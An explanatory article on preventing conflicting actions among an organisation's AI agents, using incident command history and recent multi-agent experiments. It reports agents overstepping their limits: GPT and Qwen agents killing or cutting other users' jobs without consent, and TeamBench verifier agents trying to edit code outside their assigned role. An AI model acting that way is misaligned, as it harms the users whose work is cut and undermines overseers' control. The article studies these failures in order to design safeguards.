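# Preventing and resolving conflicting actions among AI agents in one organisation

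## Agent fleets and the rules of incident command

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, without a person approving every step. It may edit files, change database records, start and stop servers or spend from a budget. An organisation's fleet is all the agents it runs at the same time, whoever started them. Agents in a fleet often work on shared resources, meaning files, records, server groups, budgets or customer accounts that more than one agent can read or change. Actions conflict when their combined result is one the organisation did not want, even if each action alone was correct. Deconfliction means arranging actions in advance, or correcting them afterwards, so that they do not conflict.

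Emergency services have dealt with a similar problem for half a century. When fire departments, police and ambulance crews from several places work on one event, they use incident command, a standard way of organising authority, planning and information. Its rules are the most obvious model for a fleet of agents, but they were developed for people, and there is less evidence that they work than their wide adoption suggests.

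### An invented retailer

In this invented example, an online retailer runs 60 agents, which various departments set up for their own purposes. The software team has a deployment agent that installs new versions of the shop's programs. Finance has a cost agent that shuts down unneeded servers, while operations has a reliability agent that adds servers to keep the shop fast when orders rise. A security agent disconnects machines from the network when they show signs of intrusion. Customer service has a records agent that corrects customer data.

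One night the checkout page is running on 20 servers with enough work to keep eight fully busy, so the servers are 40% busy on average. Finance has told the cost agent to keep that figure at 50% or higher. The agent shuts down four servers, which leaves 16 at exactly 50%, and reports success. Ten minutes later the reliability agent checks the same group. Operations has told it to keep the figure at 40% or lower, to leave spare capacity for a rush of orders, so it starts four servers and also reports success. Ten minutes after that, the cost agent finds 20 servers at 40% and shuts down four again. The two agents repeat this cycle 24 times over an eight-hour night. The cost agent logs 96 shutdowns as savings, although the checkout page still has 20 servers in the morning.

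Neither agent made a mistake. At that load, finance's target allows at most 16 servers and operations' target requires at least 20, so no number of servers meets both. A more capable pair of agents might notice the loop, but they still would not know which target should be relaxed. That depends on how much the retailer is willing to pay for a fast checkout, which somebody at the retailer has to decide.

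Some security teams already worry about such collisions. *Cybersecurity Agent Collisions Are Coming And Could Be ‘Very Ugly’* (Alspach, 2026) reported a warning from James Robinson, chief information security officer of the security company Netskope. If an employee reports a suspicious email and every analyst on the security team has several agents running, Robinson warned, six agents may take up the report at once and all contact the same person, which he called "really, really messy and confusing". He thought agents would need a way to recognise that another agent had already claimed an incident, asked for evidence or begun a response. He compared this to early Ethernet, in which computers on one shared cable detected when their signals had collided. Robinson was describing what he expects and named no case in which it had happened.

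Khiro Mishra, who runs the security firm Shieldient, suggested to Alspach that each agent's function be defined as narrowly as possible so that agents do not overlap. That would probably reduce the number of agents acting on the suspicious email. It would not help the retailer, whose cost and reliability agents already have narrow, separate jobs but share the same servers.

### From the California fires to a national system

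In late September 1970, after weeks of Santa Ana winds, wildfires burned in California from the Oakland Hills to the Mexican border, 400 miles south. One of them, the Laguna Fire in San Diego County, drew people and equipment from more than 70 fire departments. Cole (2000), in *The Incident Command System*, puts the losses at 16 people killed and 885 homes destroyed. Cole, an assistant chief in the state's forestry and fire department, also describes fire engines from the north and south passing each other on Interstate 5, each on its way to a fire hundreds of miles away, when dispatchers could have sent both to fires nearer home.

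Those engines were all following orders. Each department had its own chain of command, and information moved up and down a department much more easily than across to its neighbour. Departments used incompatible radio frequencies and codes, and different names for the same equipment. Cole writes that jurisdictions were often "flying blind" when a fire crossed a boundary. No department could have seen the waste on the motorway from its own records, just as neither of the retailer's agents could find anything wrong in its own log.

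Seven fire agencies formed a coalition to fix this, called FIRESCOPE (Firefighting Resources of Southern California Organized for Potential Emergencies). Congress chartered it in 1972, and it worked with consultants from the RAND Corporation and the aerospace industry. StatPearls, a medical reference work, summarises the faults FIRESCOPE found: a lack of hierarchy and accountability, conflicting radio codes, too few people and resources, and "freelancing". Freelancers were individuals or specialist groups who sent themselves to an incident, or joined in, without coordinating with the other responders. Robinson's six agents would be freelancers in this sense.

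The Incident Command System that came out of this work was established in California by 1980, and within a few years the National Fire Academy was teaching it. The whole of US government adopted it after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2003 President George W. Bush signed a directive calling for one national system for incidents of every kind, and the Department of Homeland Security produced the National Incident Management System (NIMS), which includes incident command. State and local bodies must follow NIMS to receive federal preparedness money. According to the *Course Introduction* from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the first NIMS document appeared in 2004 and was revised in 2008 and 2017. The third edition, of October 2017, is still current. In May 2026 a council that reviewed FEMA proposed keeping the NIMS standards, according to NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases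 Report* (2026).

### The rules

Unity of command is the simplest rule. FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic* states that "each individual reports to only one designated supervisor", which protects people from contradictory orders. The retailer's agents already satisfy this rule. The cost agent answers only to finance and the reliability agent only to operations, yet they spend the night undoing each other's work because they have no common superior near enough to notice. Unity of command is therefore of little use without a chain of command, the hierarchy in which every supervisor at an incident leads up to one incident commander. The commander sets the objectives and approves the plan but, according to StatPearls, does not choose the specific strategies for reaching them.

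Some incidents fall to several agencies at once, such as a fire that crosses a county line or a crash that needs both firefighters and paramedics. Several people can then share the commander's post, an arrangement called unified command. They set a single list of objectives, while each agency keeps its own authority and accountability. According to Wikipedia's *Incident Command System*, the partners also appoint one operations chief between them, so crews do not receive separate orders from each partner. Under unified command, the retailer's heads of finance and operations would agree on one figure for the checkout servers before either agent started work.

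Span of control is the number of subordinates that one supervisor directs. The best-known ratio is one to five, and FEMA's *NIMS Management* gives three to seven subordinates as the normal range. FEMA calls the ratio a guideline and says that effective incident management often needs a different one, depending on the type of incident, the nature of the task, the hazards, and the distances between people and resources. A supervisor with too many subordinates can appoint intermediate supervisors or move some people elsewhere. A one-to-five ratio would require 12 first-line supervisors for 60 agents, which would use up much of the saving that agents are meant to bring. Whether the ratio is useful for software depends on how much of each agent's work a person has to look at.

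The incident action plan records objectives, tactics and assignments. StatPearls reduces it to four points: what the aim is, who is responsible for each task, how people will communicate, and what to do if someone is hurt. A plan may be spoken, but FEMA considers a written one increasingly important as an incident becomes more complex, involves several agencies or looks likely to outlast one operational period. An operational period is the time one plan covers, usually 12 hours according to Wikipedia, though it can be any length. Supervisors record results against the objectives, and the results shape the next period's objectives.

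Under the rule of common terminology, responders use fixed names for functions, resources and facilities, and speak plain English over the radio instead of number codes. Without shared terms, a cost agent's log might list four servers as idle while a reliability agent's log lists the same four as spare capacity, and a manager who reads both logs could take some time to realise that they are the same servers.

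All of this goes into the common operating picture, a single current record of the situation, the actions taken and the actions intended, open to everyone who needs it. At a large fire, part of this record is a rack of cards at the command post showing where each crew and engine is and whether it is assigned, available or out of service. The cards stay accurate because crews check in when they arrive and check out when they leave, and because they follow FEMA's rule that nobody deploys without a request. A similar record of the retailer's checkout servers would have shown within the first half hour that the same four-server change was being made and reversed.

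The command structure grows only as large as an incident requires. When one fire engine attends a burning dumpster, its officer is the incident commander and nobody fills the other posts. This flexibility helped the system spread to other fields. Software operations teams adopted it for outages. When a large website fails, one engineer acts as incident commander, others investigate and make the changes, and someone else keeps managers and customers informed. Security teams have similar practices. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at Accenture, told Alspach that two people sometimes end up on the same case, and that the system already used to manage their work can manage agents too, including "who gets primacy on the actions going forward". If he is right, the retailer may already have part of the system it needs, although one that assigns security cases would not have caught the conflict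 between two agents from finance and operations.

### How well incident command works

People who have spent their careers with incident command tend to like it. Cole sent a survey to 206 current and former senior members of California's 17 major incident teams, and about 60% replied. They rated 16 attributes of the system out of ten, and the lowest average was 6.23. The highest-rated attributes amount to what Cole calls "predetermined internal alignment", meaning roughly that people inside the system are set up to work together before the incident begins. The clearest room for improvement was in work with outsiders who do not use the system. The respondents were rating their own method, and the survey did not measure whether fires went out sooner or fewer people died.

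Field research inside one fire department gives some reason to take the veterans seriously. Incident command is very bureaucratic, with standard posts, forms and a hierarchy, but in that department it produced temporary organisations that were both reliable and flexible under volatile conditions.

The results are less encouraging outside the fire service. In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006), Buck, Trainor and Aguirre drew on nine disasters in which federal urban search and rescue teams took part. They concluded that the system is a partial solution. It works best when its users belong to one community, the demands on them are routine, and few new groups and improvised ways of working emerge. They wrote that the attempt to make it the comprehensive principle of US disaster management "probably will not succeed as intended".

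Hurricane Katrina, in 2005, was a major public test of incident command. Moynihan's *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* (2007) concluded that responders did not use it successfully, but that none of the official reviews afterwards questioned whether the approach was basically sound. His *The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (2008) then studied these hierarchies as networks of separate organisations. Wikipedia's summary of research on after-action reports points to the same conditions that Buck and his co-authors had found. Coordination was better where members already trusted one another and had working relationships, and worse where they contested the command's authority or differed widely among themselves.

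Disputes over authority are easier to resolve in a company than in a disaster response. Incident commanders can direct only people whom someone has the legal power to place under their command, and a hurricane brings together cities, counties, charities and private firms with no common superior. The retailer's 60 agents all run on the company's own accounts, under managers who ultimately report to the same chief executive. If finance and operations disagree about the checkout servers, someone above them can settle it quickly.

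Research has not settled how much good incident command does. Jensen and Thompson reviewed the literature in 2016 and found it scant but growing. They judged that it "suggests that the system may be limited in its usefulness". A StatPearls article explaining the system to doctors also says that evidence of better outcomes is lacking. *A literature review and analysis of the incident command system* (2016) attributes the differences among evaluators to the scale of the disasters they study, the way responders implement the system, and disagreement about the nature of the system itself.

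Defenders of incident command mostly emphasise proper implementation. Riecker (2024), in *Five Domains of Incident Management*, calls it a great tool "if implemented properly", but says most implementations he sees fall short and blames decades of poor teaching. Schapelhouman, in *It's Not Perfect, But It Does Work*, also defends the system and warns against relying on online self-study. The critics' findings are compatible with this, since people who have trained and worked together are likely to form the community that Buck and his co-authors describe. Still, the defence is a little too convenient, because if every failure is blamed on implementation, nothing can count against the system, even though a method that most agencies cannot carry out properly has a real defect.

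A rule that responders must check in before acting can be enforced more strictly on agents than on people. A fire crew that never learned to check in will drive straight to the fire, but a company can configure its servers to refuse changes from any agent without a current assignment, even if the agent has misunderstood the rule. This works only for rules that a machine can check. Servers cannot enforce the mutual trust and knowledge of one another's habits that people develop, and whether agents need some counterpart to these is an open question.

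### Where agents differ from responders

Speed is the most obvious difference. A 12-hour operational period suits people who work in shifts, but in that time the retailer's two agents would complete 36 rounds, and even a check every ten minutes is slow for software. Managers who revise a plan at each shift change can settle the targets in advance, which would have prevented this loop. They cannot catch a new conflict while it is happening, so the software has to do some of the detecting and deciding.

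Agents can also be slow to act after reading the state of a resource, because many of them reason at length first. Suppose the cost agent reads the list of idle servers at 2:00, and at 2:02 the deployment agent starts installing a new version of the checkout on one of them. At 2:04 the cost agent shuts that server down, because it was idle when the agent read the list. Unlike a firefighter, who looks at a door before opening it however long it took to get there, an agent looks again only if its instructions or tools require it to.

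Crews from different stations also bring different habits and local knowledge, which makes them less likely to all act the same way. Copies of one AI model that have the same information tend to make the same choice. Six copies may well all pick the same task as the most urgent, and if each is instructed to give way when it meets another agent, all six may give way and leave the task undone. Differences among human responders do cause plenty of trouble, as the radio codes of 1970 did.

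In other respects, agents are easier to manage than a human crew. A company can pause an agent halfway through a task, read its records and resume it hours later. It can also run copies of the agents on a copy of the servers to see what they would do. But the systems around a paused agent keep running. If the retailer stops the deployment agent partway through an installation, customers keep ordering from a checkout that has the old version on half its servers and the new version on the rest. Agents are also so easy to copy that people can add them without a request from anyone in charge of the incident. A fire department takes months to train a recruit, but an analyst can start six more agents in a minute.

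Personal responsibility, which FEMA lists among the principles of accountability, is the rule that carries over least to agent fleets. A fire captain who ignores the plan has to answer for it afterwards. The cost agent cannot be held responsible in that way, but the person who gave it the 50% target can, if the retailer recorded who that was.

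## Deciding which agent and which person has authority

The retailer has to know that four of its agents can change the checkout servers before it can settle how many servers to run. A register of agents shows this overlap. For each agent, it lists one owner, one supervisor, the resources the agent may change, and a limit on each kind of change. For each shared resource, it also names one accountable person who has the authority, information and time to decide what happens to the resource, and who answers for the result.

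An agent's owner is the manager who set its targets. Its supervisor is the one person who can give it orders during a shift, as unity of command requires. At the retailer the owners are department heads, who are probably asleep at three in the morning, so the supervisors are more junior staff. This is what the register might look like for the five agents:

| Agent | Owner | Supervisor | May change | Limit |
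|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Head of software | Release manager | Programs on the checkout servers; layout of the customer database | Five servers at a time; one layout change a day |
| Cost | Head of finance | Budget analyst | Checkout servers (shut down only) | Four at a time, 12 a night |
| Reliability | Head of operations | Duty engineer | Checkout servers (start only) | Four at a time, 40 running in total |
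| Security | Head of security | Duty security analyst | Network connection of any server | Two servers an hour |
| Records | Head of customer service | Records team leader | Entries in the customer database | 200 customers a day |

The head of operations is the accountable person for the checkout servers, and the head of customer service for the customer database.

Sorting the table by resource reveals overlaps that a manager would miss when reading it one row at a time. Four agents can change the checkout servers, which makes six pairs that might conflict. The deployment and records agents both change the customer database, which makes a seventh. Five agents form only ten pairs, but 60 would form 1,770, and the retailer would then want a program to do the sorting.

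The clash between the cost and reliability agents is obvious, but the register also shows others that people may not have thought of. A server that the security agent has disconnected serves no customers and therefore looks idle, so the cost agent may shut it down and erase the memory that investigators wanted to examine. The deployment agent may split the address field in the customer database in two while the records agent is correcting addresses in the old field. Other overlaps are harmless, so people have to judge each one that the register shows. For example, the retailer wants the reliability agent to start new servers to replace the disconnected ones.

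The limits catch some of what the sorting misses. A limit of four servers at a time would not have stopped the night-long loop, because every step in it was small. But a limit of 12 shutdowns a night would have blocked the cost agent's fourth attempt, an hour after its first, and given the budget analyst a reason to ask why.

All this assumes that agents keep to their entries. If the cost agent's account on the servers also allows it to delete them, "shut down only" is just an instruction. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared describing roles to agents with enforcing them. It split programming tasks among a planner that read the full requirements, an executor that edited the code and a verifier that accepted or rejected the result. In some runs the agents were only told their roles, and in others the operating system blocked whatever lay outside each role. Over 400 valid runs,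 the teams passed about equally often either way, but the verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times without enforcement and 72 times with it. A manager who looked only at the pass rate would have missed this, and on a live server unauthorised edits could matter a great deal.

The same experiments give reason not to let an agent replace the human supervisor. When verifier agents gave a verdict on work that an automatic grader had failed, they approved it 49% of the time, or 22% if runs without a verdict count as rejections. Human supervision may not solve the problem, because participants who worked alongside agents often began approving work quickly. Making a person accountable for the work provides little protection if they don't have time to examine it.

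### The World Trade Center, 2001

In July 2001, New York City Mayor Rudolph Giuliani updated a directive meant to prevent "potential conflict among responding agencies" in emergencies. It designated one agency as incident commander for each type of emergency and made the mayor's Office of Emergency Management the coordinator between agencies at the scene. But the fire and police departments each considered themselves operationally autonomous, according to *Heroism and Horror*, chapter nine of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report.

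An older agreement may have encouraged them. *The Emergency Response Operations* (Lawson and Vettori, 2005), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a 1994 police and fire protocol that put the ranking fire officer in command at any fire. Under the protocol, members of each department were to take orders through their own chain of command while senior officers from the two departments conferred. On 11 September the chiefs did not work together at one command post, and only the commissioners and the mayor above them formed anything like a unified command.

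During the response to the attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, the fire department ran its operation from West Street, while the police directed their rescue teams from the corner of Church and Vesey Streets. The two posts could not reach each other by hand-held radio, and neither department had a liaison officer at the other's post until both towers had fallen. Mayor Giuliani later defended the separation, writing that fire chiefs needed to see the buildings and the police needed telephone lines to protect the rest of the city. Lawson and Vettori grant that this had merit, but the damage came from the lack of any dependable link between the posts.

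Events in the two lobbies show how little the directive did by itself. At about 9:15 a police rescue team in the North Tower tried to check in with the fire chiefs, who rebuffed it. The emergency management staff there did not intervene, and the team climbed anyway. In the South Tower an emergency management officer made sure that a second police team reported to the fire chief, and the two agreed that the police would support the firefighters. A third team entered the North Tower on another level and did not try to check in.

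The departments did not share information either. Police helicopters were circling the towers, but fire chiefs in the North Tower lobby received no reports from them, and one chief said that people watching television knew more than he did. At 9:51 a police pilot warned that large pieces of the South Tower might fall, and the tower collapsed eight minutes later. A police officer who saw the collapse ordered his teams out of the North Tower and told them why. A fire chief also ordered an evacuation within a minute, but he did not know that the South Tower had collapsed, and most of the fire department's orders did not mention it. Some firefighters who heard the orders did not hurry. Several survivors believed that they and others would have left faster if they had known about the collapse.

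The attack killed 343 members of the fire department, 37 Port Authority police officers and 23 city police officers. The 9/11 Commission declined to attribute many of those deaths to poor coordination, because it found too many variables to quantify the effect responsibly. It judged that the lack of coordination had not harmed the evacuation of civilians. It also found that, contrary to a popular story, no police helicopter predicted either collapse before the South Tower fell. The fire department learned of that collapse from one of its own boats, as early as the police did, but failed to tell its people at the site. At most 32 of the fire companies sent to the North Tower were inside it, and at least 24 of those received the instruction to leave.

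Lawson and Vettori went further and concluded that responders likely died because of slow information sharing and inadequate communications. Their finding covers failures within each department as well as between departments, and they did not estimate how many deaths these failures caused. The two investigations are therefore compatible, and neither supports a claim that a single command post would have saved a specific number of lives.

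A third aircraft hit the Pentagon at 9:37 that morning, and the county fire department took command within four minutes. Its incident commander could see the site and cleared the damaged area at 9:55, two minutes before part of the building fell, and no responder was hurt. The Commission credited incident command, a regional approach and the trust that agencies had built by training together. It also cautioned that the two disasters were not comparable, because the Pentagon fire was a single incident and was not 1,000 feet above the ground.

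New York's directive, much like a line in the retailer's register, named who was responsible for something. It took effect in the South Tower lobby because an officer was there to apply it. On the retailer's servers, access rules can enforce the register every time. They don't help with the harder problem of getting the right information to whoever is in charge.

### Three ways to arrange authority

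The simplest arrangement is to divide the resources so that no two agents can change the same one. The retailer could let only the reliability agent start and stop checkout servers, and leave the cost agent to look for savings among test machines and old backups. That would end the loop, but finance would lose its say over the checkout, which may be where most of the money goes. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, recommends long-running teams of separate agents only when their tasks are independent. It warns that if one agent's work affects another's, neither will be aware of it.

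A second option is a lead agent with helpers. The cost and reliability agents would send proposals to the lead, which could see that one proposal undid the other. Only the lead could change the number of servers. Anthropic suggests starting with this arrangement in most cases. However, everything has to pass through the lead, and details get lost along the way. Kim and colleagues measured a similar loss between their planner and executor. The planner's messages contained 79% of the critical terms in the requirements on average, but only 24% appeared in the executor's commands and their results. The real loss may be smaller, because an executor can follow a requirement without repeating its wording.

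A lead agent also needs someone to set its priorities, because it can satisfy incompatible targets from finance and operations no better than the two agents did. Under unified command, the two department heads would replace those targets with a shared range, such as keeping servers 40% to 50% busy. The cost agent would act only below that range and the reliability agent only above it. With 20 servers at 40%, neither agent would have acted all night. Agreeing on the range might take the two managers half an hour, which is worthwhile for the checkout servers, but they could not do it for every file that two agents share.

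### One agent for everybody, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the retailer's problem. Several users drew on one resource for different purposes. In some runs a single agent, the coordinator, received all the users' requests. In others each user had a separate agent, and these agents either could or could not message each other. The study covers 77 scenarios in four environments, normally with 20 runs of each scenario under each arrangement, and up to five models per environment. The models could handle each request on its own, so a poor team result would mostly reflect poor coordination. The researchers are releasing 74 of the scenarios as a public test called MAMUBench.

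In the first environment, between four and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that AI providers charge for. The budget was never enough for all the jobs. In one scenario, they needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million. With Claude Opus 5 as coordinator, the system achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for a team of Opus 5 agents that could talk to each other and 7% for a team that could not. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 32%, 12% and 2% in the same three arrangements.

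Many agents in the larger teams never acted. Among Sonnet 5 agents that could talk, the share that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. For GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, it fell from 82% to 25%. Other agents took authority they did not have. GPT and Qwen agents killed or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times a run, as counted by a Claude model whose judgments the researchers did not check against people's. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times a run and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Some jobs had to be cut, and agents that avoided interfering often did not cut them.

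Paliskara and colleagues then gave the Claude teams a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Some leads had the only tools for changing jobs, and others could only advise. Teams with either kind of lead beat the leaderless team at every size. Teams whose lead was told to rank jobs by value also beat the single coordinator at sizes of four and eight, but not at 16.

The second environment was a queue for merging code. Four users each wanted a faulty change repaired and added to a shared program before a release deadline, but there was not enough testing capacity for all four. Over three scenarios, teams achieved 81% of the best feasible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while coordinators achieved 92% and 93%. The teams hardly ranked the changes, and their merging order matched the order of value for 19% to 49% of pairs, compared with at least 97% for coordinators. The researchers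 then gave every agent the release manager's list of priorities and had a lead drop the last change at the outset. Both models reached 97% of the best feasible value, although with only five runs per scenario. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priorities and no lead. Sonnet 5 agents also managed without a lead if they were told to drop the last change. Most of the benefit here seems to have come from the list of priorities.

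The third environment was a fully booked clinic. Urgent patients called during the morning, and an agent could fit one in only by moving a routine appointment. A run counted each case as a success if the urgent patient got a slot in time and the displaced patient got a new one. In half the scenarios each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, and in the other half the facts arrived over several calls. These are the success rates for coordinators and for teams that could talk:

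| Model | Facts in one call: coordinator | Facts in one call: team | Facts over several calls: coordinator | Facts over several calls: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

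Teams trailed in every column, usually by more when the facts were scattered. Missing facts explain only part of this. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed to book a patient with scattered facts in time, at least one agent had all the facts it needed by the end of the run. Messages did not help much either. On the runs completed both with and without messages, Opus 5 teams did better without them, at 81.0% against 69.5%, probably because the agents could already read shared patient notes.

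The researchers tried giving agents clearer instructions, telling them to offer urgent patients only same-day visits, to act on information from other callers, and to book before the call ended. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams. With these instructions, both sets of teams did much better than the coordinators, but the coordinators did not have the extra instructions, so the comparison slightly favours the teams.

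In the last environment, personal assistants filled a shared food order or split the cost of a booking for groups of up to 16 people. One person in each group had a special request, such as eating early because of a medicine. Coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams. Other agents almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in roughly half of the runs that agent checked out before receiving it. Giving one lead the sole right to check out made little difference: when the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases, the lead honoured 47.4% of requests, against 45.5% for a plain rerun. A program that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the rate to 73.1% for Opus 5 and 62.3% for Sonnet 5.

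A designated leader therefore helped when nobody had decided what came first, but not when the agent in charge acted before it had the facts. The fire chiefs in the North Tower lobby were in a similar position.

### A chief executive that made little difference

Results from a larger experiment look less favourable to leaders. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of 10 to 80 agents that had 12 hours to build a fantasy browser game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a store of code. Anthropic used three prompts. In the first, it only asked the agents to form teams and cooperate. In the second, it prescribed the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. In the third, it appointed one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

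The three prompts made little difference. The games were bad under all of them, with unplayable speeds and inscrutable interfaces.

The choice of model mattered much more. Anthropic counted how many pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) the agents merged. In swarms of 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests and merged few. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because the agents hardly worked together. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files and left other agents' files alone. These agents divided resources without anyone imposing it, which prevented conflicts but did not produce a good game. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files to a fair degree and merged most of its changes.

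A difference between the tasks helps reconcile the two sets of results. In the token budget and the merge queue, the models could do every part of the work and lacked only an order of priority. A lead told to rank by value supplied one, and so did a list from the release manager. A chief executive in the game experiment had a title and the right to assign work, but no comparable rule for deciding what would make the game better. Anthropic says that its models have poor taste in games and need a lot of human direction. If every game is bad, the experiment can hardly show that one form of leadership works better than another.

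The game swarms were also mostly larger than the teams in *Worse Together*, where leads had already lost their advantage over a coordinator at 16 users. Sonnet 5 was the only model in both experiments. Anthropic averaged its merging figures over the three prompts, which may hide some effect the chief executive had on conflicts. Even if the chief executive lacked real control over the tools, that would not explain the difference in results, because leads that could only advise also improved the token-budget teams.

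It makes sense for the retailer to start by dividing the resources it can, and to save its managers' attention for the few that two departments both need. A lead agent can then apply the range the managers have agreed. Appointing the lead first and leaving it to work out the priorities has much less support.

### What the law requires of a human overseer

The European Union's AI Act will require organisations to assign human overseers to some agents. The duty applies to high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants or assesses whether people are creditworthy. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training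 and authority, and to give them the support they need.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. An amendment this year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the Act's listed high-risk areas, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the human oversight obligations themselves did not change. None of the retailer's five agents is likely to count as high-risk, but an agent that ranked applicants for its warehouse jobs would.

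Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework, which covers ordinary business agents too, advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access, allocate responsibility among the people involved, and set checkpoints where a human must approve an action.

Article 26 requires overseers to be assigned to AI systems. Even if it applied to the retailer's agents, the company could comply fully by appointing one well-trained overseer for the cost agent and another for the reliability agent, and still have nobody with authority over the number of checkout servers. The register therefore lists a person accountable for the servers themselves.

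## Recording intended actions before agents act

The retailer's register shows which agents may change the checkout servers, but not which of them is about to do so. The cost agent was therefore able to shut down a server on which the deployment agent had just started an installation, although both agents did only what the register allowed. To avoid the conflict, one of them needed information about what the other would do in the next few minutes.

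A claim supplies that information. It is a recorded statement that an agent intends to act on a named resource, and the agent files it before acting, in a place where every other agent has to look. For a larger installation at 3:00, the deployment agent's claim might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Resource | Checkout servers 1 to 5 |
| Intended change | Install the new version of the checkout |
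| Start and end | 3:00 to 3:10 |
| Owner | Deployment agent, for the head of software |
| Priority | Normal |

Other agents can tell from the resource and the times whether the claim concerns them. The intended change matters because some actions are compatible. For example, the cost agent can read how busy server 3 is while the installation runs. If there is a dispute, people can see from the owner's name whom to call. Priority determines which action gives way, so a routine installation should yield when the security agent needs to disconnect a machine that shows signs of intrusion. The security agent should still file a claim, even if it does so at the moment it acts, because otherwise the deployment agent cannot know why a server has become unreachable.

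Claims help with actions that overlap in time. They would not have stopped the night-long loop between the cost and reliability agents, which acted ten minutes apart, because neither agent would have found a current claim by the other. The two agents needed a shared target.

### Claims that expire

An agent that crashes cannot withdraw its claim, and a claim that nobody withdraws could block the servers all night. The usual remedy is a lease, a claim that expires unless its holder renews it. Suppose the installation takes five minutes per server and the retailer uses ten-minute leases:

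- **3:00** The deployment agent takes a lease on servers 1 to 5, which runs until 3:10.
- **3:05** It has finished server 1 and renews the lease, which now runs until 3:15.
- **3:07** The agent crashes, leaving server 2 half installed.
- **3:09** The cost agent asks to shut down server 4. The lease is still in force, so the system refuses.
- **3:15** The lease expires because nobody has renewed it.
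- **3:16** The cost agent asks again and gets a lease on server 4.

Without the crash, the deployment agent would have finished at 3:25 and released the lease at once, instead of leaving it to run out.

The crash blocked the servers for eight minutes. With a one-hour lease, it would have blocked them until 4:00. A one-minute lease would free them sooner, but an agent that reasons for two minutes at a stretch would lose its lease while working normally. The program that runs the agent could renew the lease automatically, but it would also keep renewing the lease of a stuck agent. A limit on the total time, perhaps 40 minutes for a job that normally takes 25, would end those renewals.

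Expiry does not repair server 2, but an agent that looked only at the claims would treat the server as free. The system should therefore hold back any server on which work had begun and alert the release manager. The deployment agent may also have only been slow, in which case it might resume at 3:17 and start installing on server 4 as if it still held the lease. Only a check of the lease at the moment of the change can prevent that.

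### The Black Hawk shootdown, 1994

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. All four aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, a coalition effort to protect Kurdish refugees, which kept Iraqi aircraft out of the airspace north of the 36th parallel. The weather was clear, and the same AWACS, a radar aircraft with a crew of air traffic controllers, was controlling both flights.

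The operation recorded intended flights in a daily order that listed flying times and identification codes. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported in its 1997 review *Operation Provide Comfort* that the order gave "as required" instead of times for the Black Hawks because their schedules were uncertain. In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey explain that the order held so little because the Army's weekly helicopter schedules were too incomplete to plan with and its daily updates came too late for the next day's order. Nobody from the helicopter detachment had attended the Air Force's weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months.

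The official investigation found that neither the operation's staff nor its air staff had asked for timely details of the helicopter flights. According to the investigation's opinion, which GAO reprinted, other crews normally learned the helicopters' locations only if the helicopter crews radioed the AWACS and its controllers passed the information on.

That morning the Black Hawk pilots reported that they were leaving the border town of Zakhu for "Lima", a code name for Irbil, deep inside the zone. The controller did not know which town Lima was and did not look it up. He thought the helicopters would stay near the boundary, as they usually did. Their radar signals then faded among the mountains, and the symbol marking them as helicopters disappeared from the controllers' screens. The F-15 pilots twice reported unknown aircraft, but nobody told them that friendly helicopters were in the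 area.

The fighters could also send an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. For one type of query, aircraft were supposed to use code 42 outside the zone and code 52 inside it, but the Black Hawks were still using 42 inside the zone. The head of the investigation blamed this for the lack of an answer. GAO disagreed because, with the settings the fighter pilots described, their equipment should have shown a reply whichever code the Black Hawks used. Nobody has established why it didn't show one.

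The helicopter crews also could not hear the fighters, which were on a different radio frequency. Changing frequency would not have been enough, since the F-15s had anti-jamming radios that the Black Hawks lacked, and no procedure required the fighter pilots to switch to ordinary mode to communicate with them. Each F-15 made one pass, probably too fast and too far away for its pilot to see the helicopters' markings, and the lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters.

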